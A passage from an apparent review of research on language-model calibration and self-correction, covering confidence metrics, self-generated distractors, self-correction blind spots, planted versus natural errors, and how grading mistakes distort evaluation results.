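Researchers still have good reasons to use multiple choice. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose it for *Beyond the Final Layer*, a study of calibration in over 100 languages, because the correctness labels are unambiguous and the probability of the chosen option is an obvious confidence score. But their results show how large the guessing effect could be. On a translated version of MMLU, a Llama 3 model had an accuracy of 61% and an AUROC of 0.80 in English, but averaged 41% and 0.64 over 14 other languages.

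If the model either knew an answer or guessed blindly among the four options, the formula would give a ceiling of 0.89 in English and about 0.76 in the other languages. Guessing might then explain much of the difference in AUROC. This assumption is too simple, because a model that can rule out two options has an even chance on the remaining two. Real confidence scores are also well below both ceilings. Still, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference to poorer self-monitoring in other languages.

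Adding options to an open question can therefore improve ECE while worsening AUROC. An overconfident model's ECE tends to improve as its accuracy rises, but lucky guesses lower the best AUROC it could reach. Neither change shows whether the model has become better at detecting its errors.

### MMLU without its options

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) measured ECE and AUROC with and without answer options in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They removed the options from MMLU's questions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, judge whether each written answer matched the correct option. On five subjects that the team also graded by hand, the accuracy figures from GPT-3.5 Turbo's grading were off by almost nine percentage points on average, so its labels were noisy. The models that answered the questions were small open ones from Meta and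 the French company Mistral, all long since replaced.

With options, the probability of the chosen letter separated right answers from wrong ones well, and did so better in the more accurate models. Without options, the length-normalised probability of the written answer generally failed to predict whether the answer was right, and better models showed no clear improvement. Accuracy explains this result less easily than it explains a difference in ECE. Lucky guesses should have lowered AUROC with options, so the comparison probably understates the gap between the formats.

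Part of the gap comes from the score, though, because an open-ended answer's probability is split among its paraphrases. To get around this, Kapoor and colleagues asked the models directly whether their open-ended answers were correct, either with a true-or-false question or by requesting a percentage. Calibration was poor and did not improve with the model's accuracy. AUROC improved slightly in more accurate models, but the best model without special training still scored far below the worst model with it.

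For that training, Kapoor and colleagues collected about 20,000 questions from 16 other datasets, had the models answer them, and labeled the answers right or wrong. They tried three ways of learning from these labels:

- A small classifier read the model's internal state and predicted whether the answer was right, with the model itself left unchanged.
- The same classifier was combined with LoRA, a technique that adjusts a model by training a small set of added parameters.
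- LoRA trained the model to reply to a written question about whether the answer was correct.

Training improved both ECE and AUROC in both formats. With options, the small classifier on an unchanged model was enough to beat the untrained methods, but without options, good results required adjusting the model itself. A plausible explanation is that the model's internal state contains information about errors in both cases, but this information is harder to extract when the answer is free text. About a thousand graded examples were almost as useful as the full 20,000.

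What the models learned in one format carried over to the other, more easily from open answers to multiple choice than the reverse. The classifier on an unchanged model failed to transfer from multiple choice to open answers. The version that adjusted the model and asked it a written question succeeded, and did better on open answers than the classifier trained on them. Judging open answers and judging multiple-choice answers therefore draw on some of the same skills.

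Part of the skill is only recognizing which questions are hard. One test kept the questions and the right/wrong labels in the training data but replaced every answer with an incorrect option. A model trained on this data could learn only which questions tended to be answered incorrectly, because the answers were now unrelated to the labels. It still did about as well as the classifier on an unchanged model, but clearly worse than a model trained on its real answers. The full training therefore also taught the models something about the answers.

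Kapoor and colleagues also tried the trained models on 62 easy programming problems, a kind of task missing from the training data.

| Model | Problems solved | ECE, untrained → trained | AUROC, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 0.702 → 0.214 | 0.662 → 0.851 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 21.0% | 0.527 → 0.561 | 0.471 → 0.702 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.2% | 0.410 → 0.464 | 0.569 → 0.800 |

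The trained models ranked their programs much better in all three cases, but two of them became slightly worse calibrated. Judged by ECE alone, training would appear to have harmed those two models. The figure for Llama-2-7B is weak evidence on its own because the model solved only two problems.

### Distractors that the model writes itself

In ordinary use, the model has no list of options that is certain to contain the right answer. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) therefore has the model produce its own alternatives. The method, DINCo (distractor-normalized coherence), is based on the idea that models are suggestible. When a model knows little about a subject, a claim's presence in the prompt alone may raise the model's confidence in it. A model with no information about a person might put 60% on a birth year of 1980 and,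 when asked separately, 60% on 1990.

To check this, the researchers had Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions and added up its confidence in them, correcting for duplicates. If the model's confidences in incompatible answers were coherent, they would add up to no more than 1. The total was often higher, and both its mean and its median were larger for questions the model got wrong. For some of those questions, however, the model had low confidence in every candidate, and the total was near zero.

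DINCo uses this total to correct the confidence in the model's main answer. It first searches for other answers that the model considers probable. It then asks the model about each answer in a separate prompt, and divides the confidence in the main answer by the total:

corrected confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σᵢ uᵢ dᵢ cᵢ)

Here c₀ is the confidence in the main answer and cᵢ the confidence in distractor i. A second, much smaller model compares the statements and supplies two weights. The weight uᵢ is low if distractor i repeats another distractor, and dᵢ is low if distractor i doesn't contradict the main answer. Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia with a confidence of 0.9, but also gives 0.8 to Canberra and 0.3 to Melbourne. With both weights at 1, the total is 2.0 and the confidence in Sydney drops to 0.45. If the model had given Canberra and Melbourne confidences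 near 0, the total would have stayed near 0.9 and the confidence in Sydney would have remained at 0.9. The method can therefore expose a wrong answer only when the model also gives substantial confidence to competing answers.

Each candidate answer needs its own prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that a model that sees all the candidates together, as in Chhikara's closed format, can use simple arithmetic to make its percentages add up to 100. This would hide the inconsistency that otherwise shows that the model doesn't know the answer.

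DINCo's last step averages the corrected confidence with agreement among repeated samples. The table gives ECE and then AUROC for each stage, with P(True) as the starting score. For the biographies, the researchers scored individual claims instead of whole answers.

| Test and model | P(True) | P(True), corrected | Agreement | DINCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
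| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.088 / 0.762 |
| Biographies, Qwen3-8B | 0.433 / 0.625 | 0.191 / 0.681 | 0.162 / 0.771 | 0.076 / 0.767 |
| Biographies, Gemma-3-4B | 0.527 / 0.683 | 0.123 / 0.726 | 0.197 / 0.787 | 0.172 / 0.793 |

DINCo had a lower ECE than agreement in every row. Its advantage in AUROC was much smaller, and almost zero on the biographies. On SimpleQA, the plain probability of the answer's wording had a slightly higher AUROC than DINCo for both models, at 0.800 and 0.773, although its ECE for GPT-4.1 was 0.263. DINCo also needs token probabilities to work well. Without them, the researchers had to ask GPT-4.1 for a list of distractors and for stated percentages, and AUROC fell to 0.605.

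On TriviaQA, agreement among 100 samples from Qwen3-8B still performed worse than DINCo with five samples and five distractors, even though it took more than seven times as much computing.

These results isolate the effect of having alternatives better than the comparison of open and closed questions does. Each row scores the same answers with the same labels, so accuracy is equal, and the model can't pick the right answer by luck from a list that is sure to include it. Dividing by the confidence in the distractors raised the AUROC of P(True) by between 0.02 and 0.09 in all eight combinations of model and test in the paper's main results. So the lack of alternatives in open text does make self-monitoring harder, but this improvement is modest compared with the fall in GPT-4o's ECE from 0.450 to 0.037, and higher accuracy can explain nearly all of that fall.

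## Errors presented as the model's own or as someone else's

The lack of alternatives explains only part of the difficulty with open text. Models also tend to be more confident in their own answers than in a user's, so they may overlook an error of their own that they would catch in someone else's answer. Comparing a model's own answers with other people's can't show whether this happens, because the model's own errors tend to lie nearer its decision boundary. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) therefore gave models the same error in two different places.

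### The same error in two places

Suppose the question is what 1 + 1 is, and the error is the sentence "The answer is 3." In the external condition, the sentence follows the question in the user's message, and the model writes a reply. In the internal condition, the sentence begins the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. In Tsui's example, the model explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the error was in its own reply.

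The blind-spot rate compares the two conditions:

blind-spot rate = 1 − (accuracy after an internal error / accuracy after an external error)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. The rate is 0 if a model recovers equally often in both conditions, and 1 if it never recovers from internal errors. Dividing by external accuracy adjusts for errors the model lacks the ability to fix.

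Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions in which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 solutions to harder problems containing real mistakes by another language model. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 open models not trained in step-by-step reasoning. The last column gives their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after an internal error.

| Questions | Internal error | External error | Internal error, then "Wait" |
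|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The blind-spot rate averaged 64.5%, but the models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors presented as its own, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%.

The two conditions contain the same error but differ in more than who appears to have made it. When the error is in a user's message, the model has to reply, and it may work out the answer afresh without noticing the error. When the error is in its own reply, the model can stop after "The answer is 3" because the answer looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these influences, and claims an effect of conversational role, not of authorship. The score counts correct final answers, which is not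 quite the same as counting detected errors.

### Correction words

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. On school mathematics, models wrote 179.5% more words such as "Wait", "But" and "However" after external errors than after internal ones. On the harder problems, they wrote 73.6% more. These words are rare in the text ordinary chat models learn from. In five widely used training sets, at least three quarters of the examples contain none. In two sets of text written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 in one set and 170 in the other.

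Adding "Wait" after an internal error cut the blind-spot rate by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models must therefore have already had much of the necessary knowledge. All of these test answers were wrong, though, so a model that reconsidered everything would do well. The scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

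Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning that those models recovered more often from internal errors than from external ones. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 56.7% accuracy after internal errors. Adding "Wait" raised this to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Tsui also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short excerpts of reasoning models' output, which lowered its blind-spot rate by 76.0%. The improvement carried over to the mathematics problems, though nearly all the excerpts were about other subjects. The leading models now reason before they answer, so the 64.5% figure is a poor estimate of their blind-spot rate.

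It is also a poor guide to errors that models make unprompted. Tsui took wrong answers from three small open models and put each one in a user's message to the model that gave it. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the questions. A model could have caught these errors in its own answer but didn't. It may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or it may have had the knowledge and failed to use it whether the error was presented as its own or as the user's. Tsui therefore treats the range as a lower bound on the share of errors the models could have caught, and the 64.5% as a result of the controlled design.

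### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors are popular because they are easy to label. Whoever inserts a mistake knows its location, its type and the original text. Natural errors take far more work to label. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests error detection in mathematical models that AI systems build for planning problems, uses 6,292 natural outputs. Experts labeled the errors in them only by broad category, because one output can contain several interacting errors and similar types are hard to tell apart consistently.

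Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a confidence score for a system that translates questions into database queries. The researchers planted eight kinds of error from the checklist that the score used, 60 of each. The score withheld every planted error that a fixed rule could catch, and 70% to 90% of those that needed a language model's judgment. It withheld only 43.7% of the system's own wrong answers. It also withheld between a third and two fifths of the right answers used as controls, so it barely separated real errors from right answers.

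Automated reviewers of scientific papers show a similar gap. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every reviewing system did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. Human raters found that 34% of 50 sampled contradictions didn't fit coherently with the sentences around them, which may have made them easier to spot. Planted errors can still be hard to find. In *FLAWS* (2025), the leading models of the time identified at most 39.1% of the errors that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted into papers, even with ten guesses for each.

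Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compared natural and planted errors on 1,929 open-ended trivia questions. They mainly tested Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, which had to give a yes-or-no verdict on each answer.

| Wrong answers | Share that Gemma accepted as right |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own errors | 59% |
| Plausible planted answers | 31% |
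| Related but clearly wrong planted answers | 11% |
| Planted answers on an unrelated subject | 2% |

The choice of questions probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers planted wrong answers to all 1,929 questions, and Gemma could answer most of the questions correctly. Its own errors came only from questions it had got wrong, where it was less likely to know the right answer.

Training on planted errors may not teach a model to correct itself, even when those errors closely match its natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used planted errors in multiplication that covered nearly all the calculation errors the model made on its own, but training on them failed to produce self-correction. Tsui had more success training on text in which reasoning models had reconsidered their own work.

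### Mistakes that experts labeled

*Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for detecting false or unsupported text, places a third category between natural and synthetic errors. "Semi-natural" errors are ones that models really make, but under conditions that researchers have chosen to provoke them. The ReaLMistake benchmark fits this description. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, built it from 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three kinds of task:

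- writing a mathematics problem, with its solution, that meets a list of requirements
- checking each piece of information in a claim against supplied evidence
- deciding whether a factual question has an answer or contains a mistake.

The team chose tasks with objective standards. People can reasonably disagree about whether a summary includes everything important, but not about whether a mathematics problem contains a required number. The tasks also had to be hard for models but manageable for people. GPT-4 made errors in about 62% of its responses on them, and Llama in about 80%.

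Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours on the labels, or six minutes per response, and a second person verified each one. The team dropped only 3.8% of cases because of subjective judgments or errors outside its categories. When experts labeled a sample independently, they reached an average F1 of 95.7 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of reported errors that are real, with recall, the share of real errors that the grader reports:

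F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The models did much worse, mainly because of low recall. The table shows the recall of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had also written the GPT-4 responses.

| Task | Errors found in its own responses | Errors found in Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 48% | 81% |
| Fact-checking | 7% | 26% |
| Answerable questions | 12% | 45% |

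When GPT-4 reported an error in its own work, it was right between 80% and 100% of the time, so it missed errors much more often than it raised false alarms. The gap between the columns could mean that GPT-4 had trouble detecting its own mistakes, but Llama was the weaker model and may have made mistakes that were easier to spot. All twelve models tested as graders are long obsolete, so these scores don't describe current systems. The design is still useful because it gives reliable labels for errors that nobody planted.

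### Review in a fresh session

If a model overlooks errors partly because they appear in its own reply, moving the text into a new conversation should help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Claude produced 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. It then reviewed them under four conditions, three times each. Song dropped one run from the condition with a single review in the same session, because its records may not have been the model's unedited output.

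| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a new session was reliably better than a second review in the old one (p = 0.004, which means a difference this large would rarely arise by chance), but not reliably better than a single review in the old session (p = 0.26). The paper's first version had claimed that it was better than the single review too, but Song withdrew that claim after rechecking the records.

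Language differences confound even the comparison with the second review. Claude reviewed the Korean texts in English in the new sessions and in Korean in the old ones. A program matched its findings to the planted errors partly by shared keywords, which may have put the English reviews at a disadvantage. In every condition, Claude missed more than 70% of the errors. A second review may therefore work better in a fresh session, but these results don't show that a fresh session removes a blind spot.

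### Detecting, locating and correcting

Self-correction requires a model to notice an error, find the faulty step and produce a better answer. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested these abilities separately on 500 school mathematics problems with three older models. The table covers only the problems each model got wrong. For the last column, the model had to guess which step was faulty and then received that guess as a hint.

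| Model | Errors | Detected | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many errors as it detected. This is possible because a model can solve a problem again and reach the right answer without detecting the error in the earlier one. A high correction rate is therefore weak evidence of self-monitoring.

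Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 81.5% may reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong. Li also didn't compare the steps the models named with the true locations of the errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they locate mistakes. Li concludes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected eight of 30 errors with hints and five without, though with so few errors the difference could be chance.

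The Gemma experiment offers firmer evidence that detecting an error is different from correcting it. When Gemma rejected one of its own wrong trivia answers, it changed the answer 97% of the time, compared with 27% when it had accepted the answer. But its new answers were right only about a third of the time in both cases. Gemma could sometimes recognize that an answer was wrong without being able to recall the right one.

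### When models can find their own mistakes

The claim that models can't find their own mistakes comes largely from work that predates reasoning models. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed studies up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model improving its answers on general tasks through prompting alone. Some apparent successes used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. Others started from a poor prompt, so the correction only made up for bad instructions. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was producing reliable feedback, which models did badly, although they could usually improve an answer once they had it.

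According to the same survey, self-correction does work when a program can run the model's code and report what fails, or when an answer splits into parts that are easier to check than to produce. For example, if a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each person's birthplace separately. Training on large amounts of feedback also helps, and many of the successful studies used more than 100,000 examples. The small blind spots of reasoning models are consistent with this last condition, although their training differs from the methods in the survey.

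Gemma's results show that a model can find some of its errors even without such help. It answered 75.5% of the full set of 7,227 trivia questions correctly. When asked to check its answers, it rejected 32% of the wrong ones and only 2% of the right ones, so about five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. A second attempt raised its accuracy to 79.2%. It received no outside information and wrote no reasoning before its verdicts.

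Among the wrong answers, the confidence Gemma had stated earlier predicted which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.737), but the token probability of the answer's wording did not (0.481). Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's process for evaluating a finished answer is partly separate from its process for producing one.

Gemma still accepted 68% of its errors, but this figure depends on its cutoff for rejecting an answer as well as on how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Its stated confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.74, so a stricter cutoff would catch more errors but also reject more right answers.

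## A grading program that reversed a study's result

A grader's mistakes count as the model's in every measure of self-monitoring, so they can make the results badly misleading. Early versions of a 2026 study of four small open models reported that the least accurate model had the most informative confidence scores and the most accurate model had the least informative. This happened largely because the grading program rejected many right answers. The author compared the program's labels with human verdicts, repaired the program and withdrew the claim.

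### Right answers that the program rejected

The study used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral, Google's Gemma 2 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3, only one of which was trained to follow instructions. They produced 224,000 answers to questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Each answer's confidence score was its length-normalised token probability. A program graded the answers by matching them against reference answers.

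The program marked correct answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences. If the reference is "Canberra", such a program may accept "Canberra" but reject "The capital of Australia is Canberra". This lowers a wordy model's score more than a terse one's, even if both know the same facts. A check against 1,200 human verdicts found wrongful rejection rates of 53% for one model and 26% for another.

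The repaired program accepts an answer that contains the reference answer. This raised Mistral's accuracy from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its confidence scores fell from most informative of the four models' to third. In the early versions, the ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of the ranking by informativeness, a rank correlation of −1. With the repaired program's labels, the correlation was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. Four of the 24 possible rankings of four models give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so chance alone would produce one that low one time in six.

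The original pattern had seemed plausible because a more accurate model's remaining errors may lie close to its decision boundary. With better labels, the pattern mostly disappeared.

Several findings still held. Gemma 2's scores were still the least informative on both question sets, and the best model's scores were about twice as informative. All four models did worst on science and technology. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered accuracy but barely changed how informative the scores were in three of the four models.

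One finding even became stronger. Models with more informative confidence scores gained more accuracy when only the most confident half of their answers was kept. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for the Llama model without instruction training, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma 2. Part of this difference arose because the Llama model had more room to improve. With perfect confidence scores, it could have gained 48 points, and Gemma 2 only 37.

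The repair closed only about half of the gap between the program's accuracy figures and the human ones. When people judged another 630 answers, from seven models, 18.4% of those that the repaired program still rejected were right. This rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4, so the new ranking of the models is not final either. Accepting any answer that contains the reference can also mark wrong answers as right, such as "It's Sydney, not Canberra" when the reference is "Canberra".

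### Measuring self-monitoring without a two-way choice

The same paper corrects a problem with the usual measure of self-monitoring. Psychologists often study confidence with tasks that offer two choices, such as saying whether dots on a screen drifted up or down. They use the choices to calculate d′ ("d-prime"), how far apart the evidence for "up" and the evidence for "down" are on average, in standard deviations. Servajean and Servajean stress that d′ determines how much information is available when a person rates their confidence.

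A related number, meta-d′, comes from the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that a person would need in order to separate their right and wrong answers as well as their ratings did, if those ratings used all the evidence behind the choices. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the standard measure of efficiency as the ratio of the two:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the evidence, and a lower ratio means some of it was lost. The ratio lets researchers compare people who differ in skill. But a model that writes "Canberra" has not sorted the question into one of two categories, so there is no d′ to divide by.

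The study therefore used a measure from information theory. It divides the information that confidence gives about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness:

normalised information = I(confidence; correctness) / H(correctness)

For a model with accuracy a, the uncertainty in bits is:

H(correctness) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

The numerator is the average drop in this uncertainty once the confidence is known. Suppose half of a model's answers are high-confidence and half are low-confidence, and 80% of the high-confidence answers are right but only 20% of the low-confidence ones. The model is right half the time overall, so H is 1 bit. Knowing the confidence reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the measure is 0.28. It would be 0 if confidence were unrelated to correctness and 1 if correctness could always be determined from confidence. Mistral's score fell from 0.328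 with the old labels to 0.206 with the new ones.

An estimate of this kind comes out slightly above zero even for useless confidence scores, so the study also calculated the measure after shuffling the scores among the answers. The measure adjusts for how often the model is right but not for how much evidence the model had, an adjustment that d′ provides. It also reaches its maximum when confidence is always high on wrong answers and low on right ones, whereas AUROC would be 0. In this study, the measure and AUROC ranked the models identically on both question sets, so AUROC would have supported the same conclusions.

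### Grading errors at random

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows how AUROC changes when a grader flips each label with the same probability p. The calculation assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Suppose the true AUROC is A. A pair of answers, one labeled right and one labeled wrong, can then turn out in the following ways:

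- Both labels are correct, with probability (1 − p)². The answer labeled right then has the higher confidence with probability A.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability p². The pair is back to front, so the probability is 1 − A.
- Only one label is wrong, with probability 2p(1 − p). The answers are then both right or both wrong, and either is equally likely to have the higher confidence.

Adding these up gives:

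observed AUROC = A(1 − p)² + (1 − A)p² + p(1 − p) = A(1 − 2p) + p

With p = 0.2, a true AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.74. A score that is no better than guessing stays at 0.5.

The damage is greater when most answers are right. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, give a more general derivation that doesn't require equal numbers. Let P be the share of answers labeled right that really are right, and N the share labeled wrong that really are wrong. Their result simplifies to:

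observed AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(P + N − 1)

The table applies this to a true AUROC of 0.90.

| Labels flipped | Model right 50% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Grading mistakes matter more as models improve, because the fewer errors a model makes, the larger the share of answers labeled wrong that are actually right. If a model is right 90% of the time and the grader flips 10% of the labels, half of the answers labeled wrong are right. So when two models are equally good at recognizing their own errors, the same grader will make the more accurate one look worse at it.

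Random grading errors matter less when researchers compare several confidence scores on the same answers, because the errors pull every AUROC toward 0.5 by the same proportion. The best score therefore stays the best in a large sample, though chance can still change the order in a small one. Ielanskyi and colleagues had language models grade the same answers repeatedly, varying the model and the prompt. The AUROC from a single grader had a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which means an uncertainty of about ±0.08. Rival confidence methods often differ by no more than that.

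### Grading errors that depend on length

Random grading errors can't explain Mistral's result, because they would have made its confidence scores look less informative than they were, and the faulty grader made them look more informative. The right answers that the grader rejected must have been mostly ones with low token probabilities, so the scores appeared to detect Mistral's errors when the errors were the grader's.

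Length can create this kind of link. ROUGE-L, a common grading formula, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. Its F1 version combines the share of the answer's words that match with the share of the reference's words that match. If the reference is "Canberra", the correct six-word answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" gets 0.29. If the reference is "Justin Trudeau", the wrong answer "Pierre Trudeau" gets 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.3, ROUGE-L would reject the right answer and accept the wrong one.

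Many confidence scores also depend on length. With plain token probability as the confidence score, a long correct answer gets both low confidence and a low ROUGE-L score.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and half of each kind are long. A "confidence score" that only rates short answers higher than long ones has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks 20 of the 40 long right answers as wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.71, even though the score is still unrelated to whether an answer is right. Flipping 20 labels at random would leave the AUROC at 0.5 on average.

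Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with four models on four sets of factual questions, changing only the grader. The seven graders included formulas that count shared words, programs that compare meaning numerically, and language models. The choice of grader changed the ranking of the confidence methods as well as their AUROCs. As a control, the team also used the length of the answer as a confidence score. Length was competitive when the graders counted shared words or compared meaning numerically, but it came last when language models did the grading.

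To find out which graders to trust, the team had four people judge each of 450 answers. Two language models agreed with them best. Qwen2.5-72B was given the question, the reference and the answer, and judged whether the answer was right. AlignScore, a much smaller model, was trained to check whether two texts are consistent. Next came a version of ROUGE-L that counts only how much of the reference appears in the answer, so its score doesn't depend on the answer's length. But this version can give a high score to a response that lists several answers when only one of them is right.

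The word-counting graders' results also depended heavily on the cutoff. Published studies have used cutoffs between 0.1 and 1.0 for the same formula, and the best one differed between question sets and between wordy and terse models. At a bad cutoff, a grader gave almost every answer the same label.

These results concern short factual answers, where a language model only has to compare an answer with a reference, so they don't show that language models are unbiased graders in general. If the same model grades an answer and supplies the confidence score, the errors in both may coincide. Santilli and colleagues also suspect that a grader's bias toward certain vocabulary or styles could favor particular confidence methods, which would be harder to notice than an effect of length.

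Multiple-choice answers can also be misgraded. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a program that took the last option mentioned in a response as the model's choice. When a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program graded one of those other options. On one test, this gave a terser model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) keeps response length from affecting the grading by using only questions whose answer is a number or an option letter, which a program checks for an exact match.

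Language-model graders can also look better in a validation test than they are in use. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven of them on 330 constructed cases whose correct grades were known in advance. All seven graded at least 96.7% of the cases correctly, and six made no mistakes. A program with fixed rules, which could not record that a response made no choice, graded 63.3% correctly. But a later audit found that some answers in the actual study had been cut to their first 2,000 characters before grading, a problem that the test on constructed cases could not have revealed.

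### Using several graders

If the choice of grader changes the ranking, researchers can make a method look better, deliberately or not, by choosing a grader that favors it. To measure how much this could help a method, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each confidence method ranked among the top three on question-answering tests, first using the average result from several language-model graders, then using whichever grader favored that method most.

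| Confidence method | Top three, average of graders | Top three, most favorable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity (based on average token probability) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| P(True) | 25.0% | 37.5% |

Some of the disagreement between graders came from software. Standard implementations of ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of words, give zero if the reference answer has only one word. BLEU, which compares sequences of up to four words, gives zero if the reference has fewer than four words. Most references in these tests had one or two words, so even a perfect answer could score zero.

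The paper's main remedy is to use several language-model graders with different prompts, calculate the AUROC separately for each, and average the results. Using four graders roughly halved the standard deviation of the result, and using more than about ten added little benefit. All the grading for the paper cost around $40, because each verdict needed only a few tokens. Averaging reduces the effect of any one grader's quirks, but it can't remove a bias they all share.

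It also can't repair a bad reference answer. The researchers looked at the 15 TriviaQA questions that caused the most disagreement among the graders and found obvious faults in most of them. One asked what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and its reference answer was "(Wild) at", apparently a garbled "wild cat". Another asked who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year", without giving the year. Disagreement among graders can therefore help researchers find questions to fix or drop.

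Ielanskyi and colleagues also propose tests that don't require anyone to grade an answer. Some use tasks that a program can check exactly, such as writing code. Others give the model questions that the supplied text doesn't answer, or shuffle more and more words in that text, and check whether confidence falls as it should. However, answer length did very well on the shuffling test when used as a measure of confidence, so a method can pass by responding to length, which the researchers were trying to rule out.

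They combined the results with the Elo system used to rate chess players. Each match compares two confidence methods on a randomly chosen combination of model and test, and the one with the higher AUROC (or the equivalent measure) wins. A method rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of beating it. No method was best on every kind of task, and simple methods often did as well as elaborate ones. Correcting token probability for length usually made it worse, except in the shuffling test.

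### Raters who agreed on the wrong label

Researchers usually check a grading program against human grades and report how often two raters agree. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found in *Wrong with Confidence* that two people can agree closely and still apply the wrong rule. They gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one with a crucial detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

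A sensible response to the incomplete version is to ask which chief the user means. The grading rules counted such a reply as abstaining, but the raters labeled most of these replies as errors. They agreed on 92.5% of the 120 factual responses that both had graded. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was a high 0.853. That agreement included shared mistakes, because 19 of the 120 responses only asked for clarification and both raters had labeled all 19 as wrong.

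With help from an AI model, the team then reviewed all 468 factual replies that contained a request for clarification or a refusal, and changed 247 labels to "abstained", 238 of them on incomplete questions. Excluding abstentions, the models' answers were then wrong 39.1% of the time on complete questions and 52.0% on incomplete ones. Counting all 238 replies as errors would have raised the second figure to about 68% and more than doubled the apparent harm from the missing detail.

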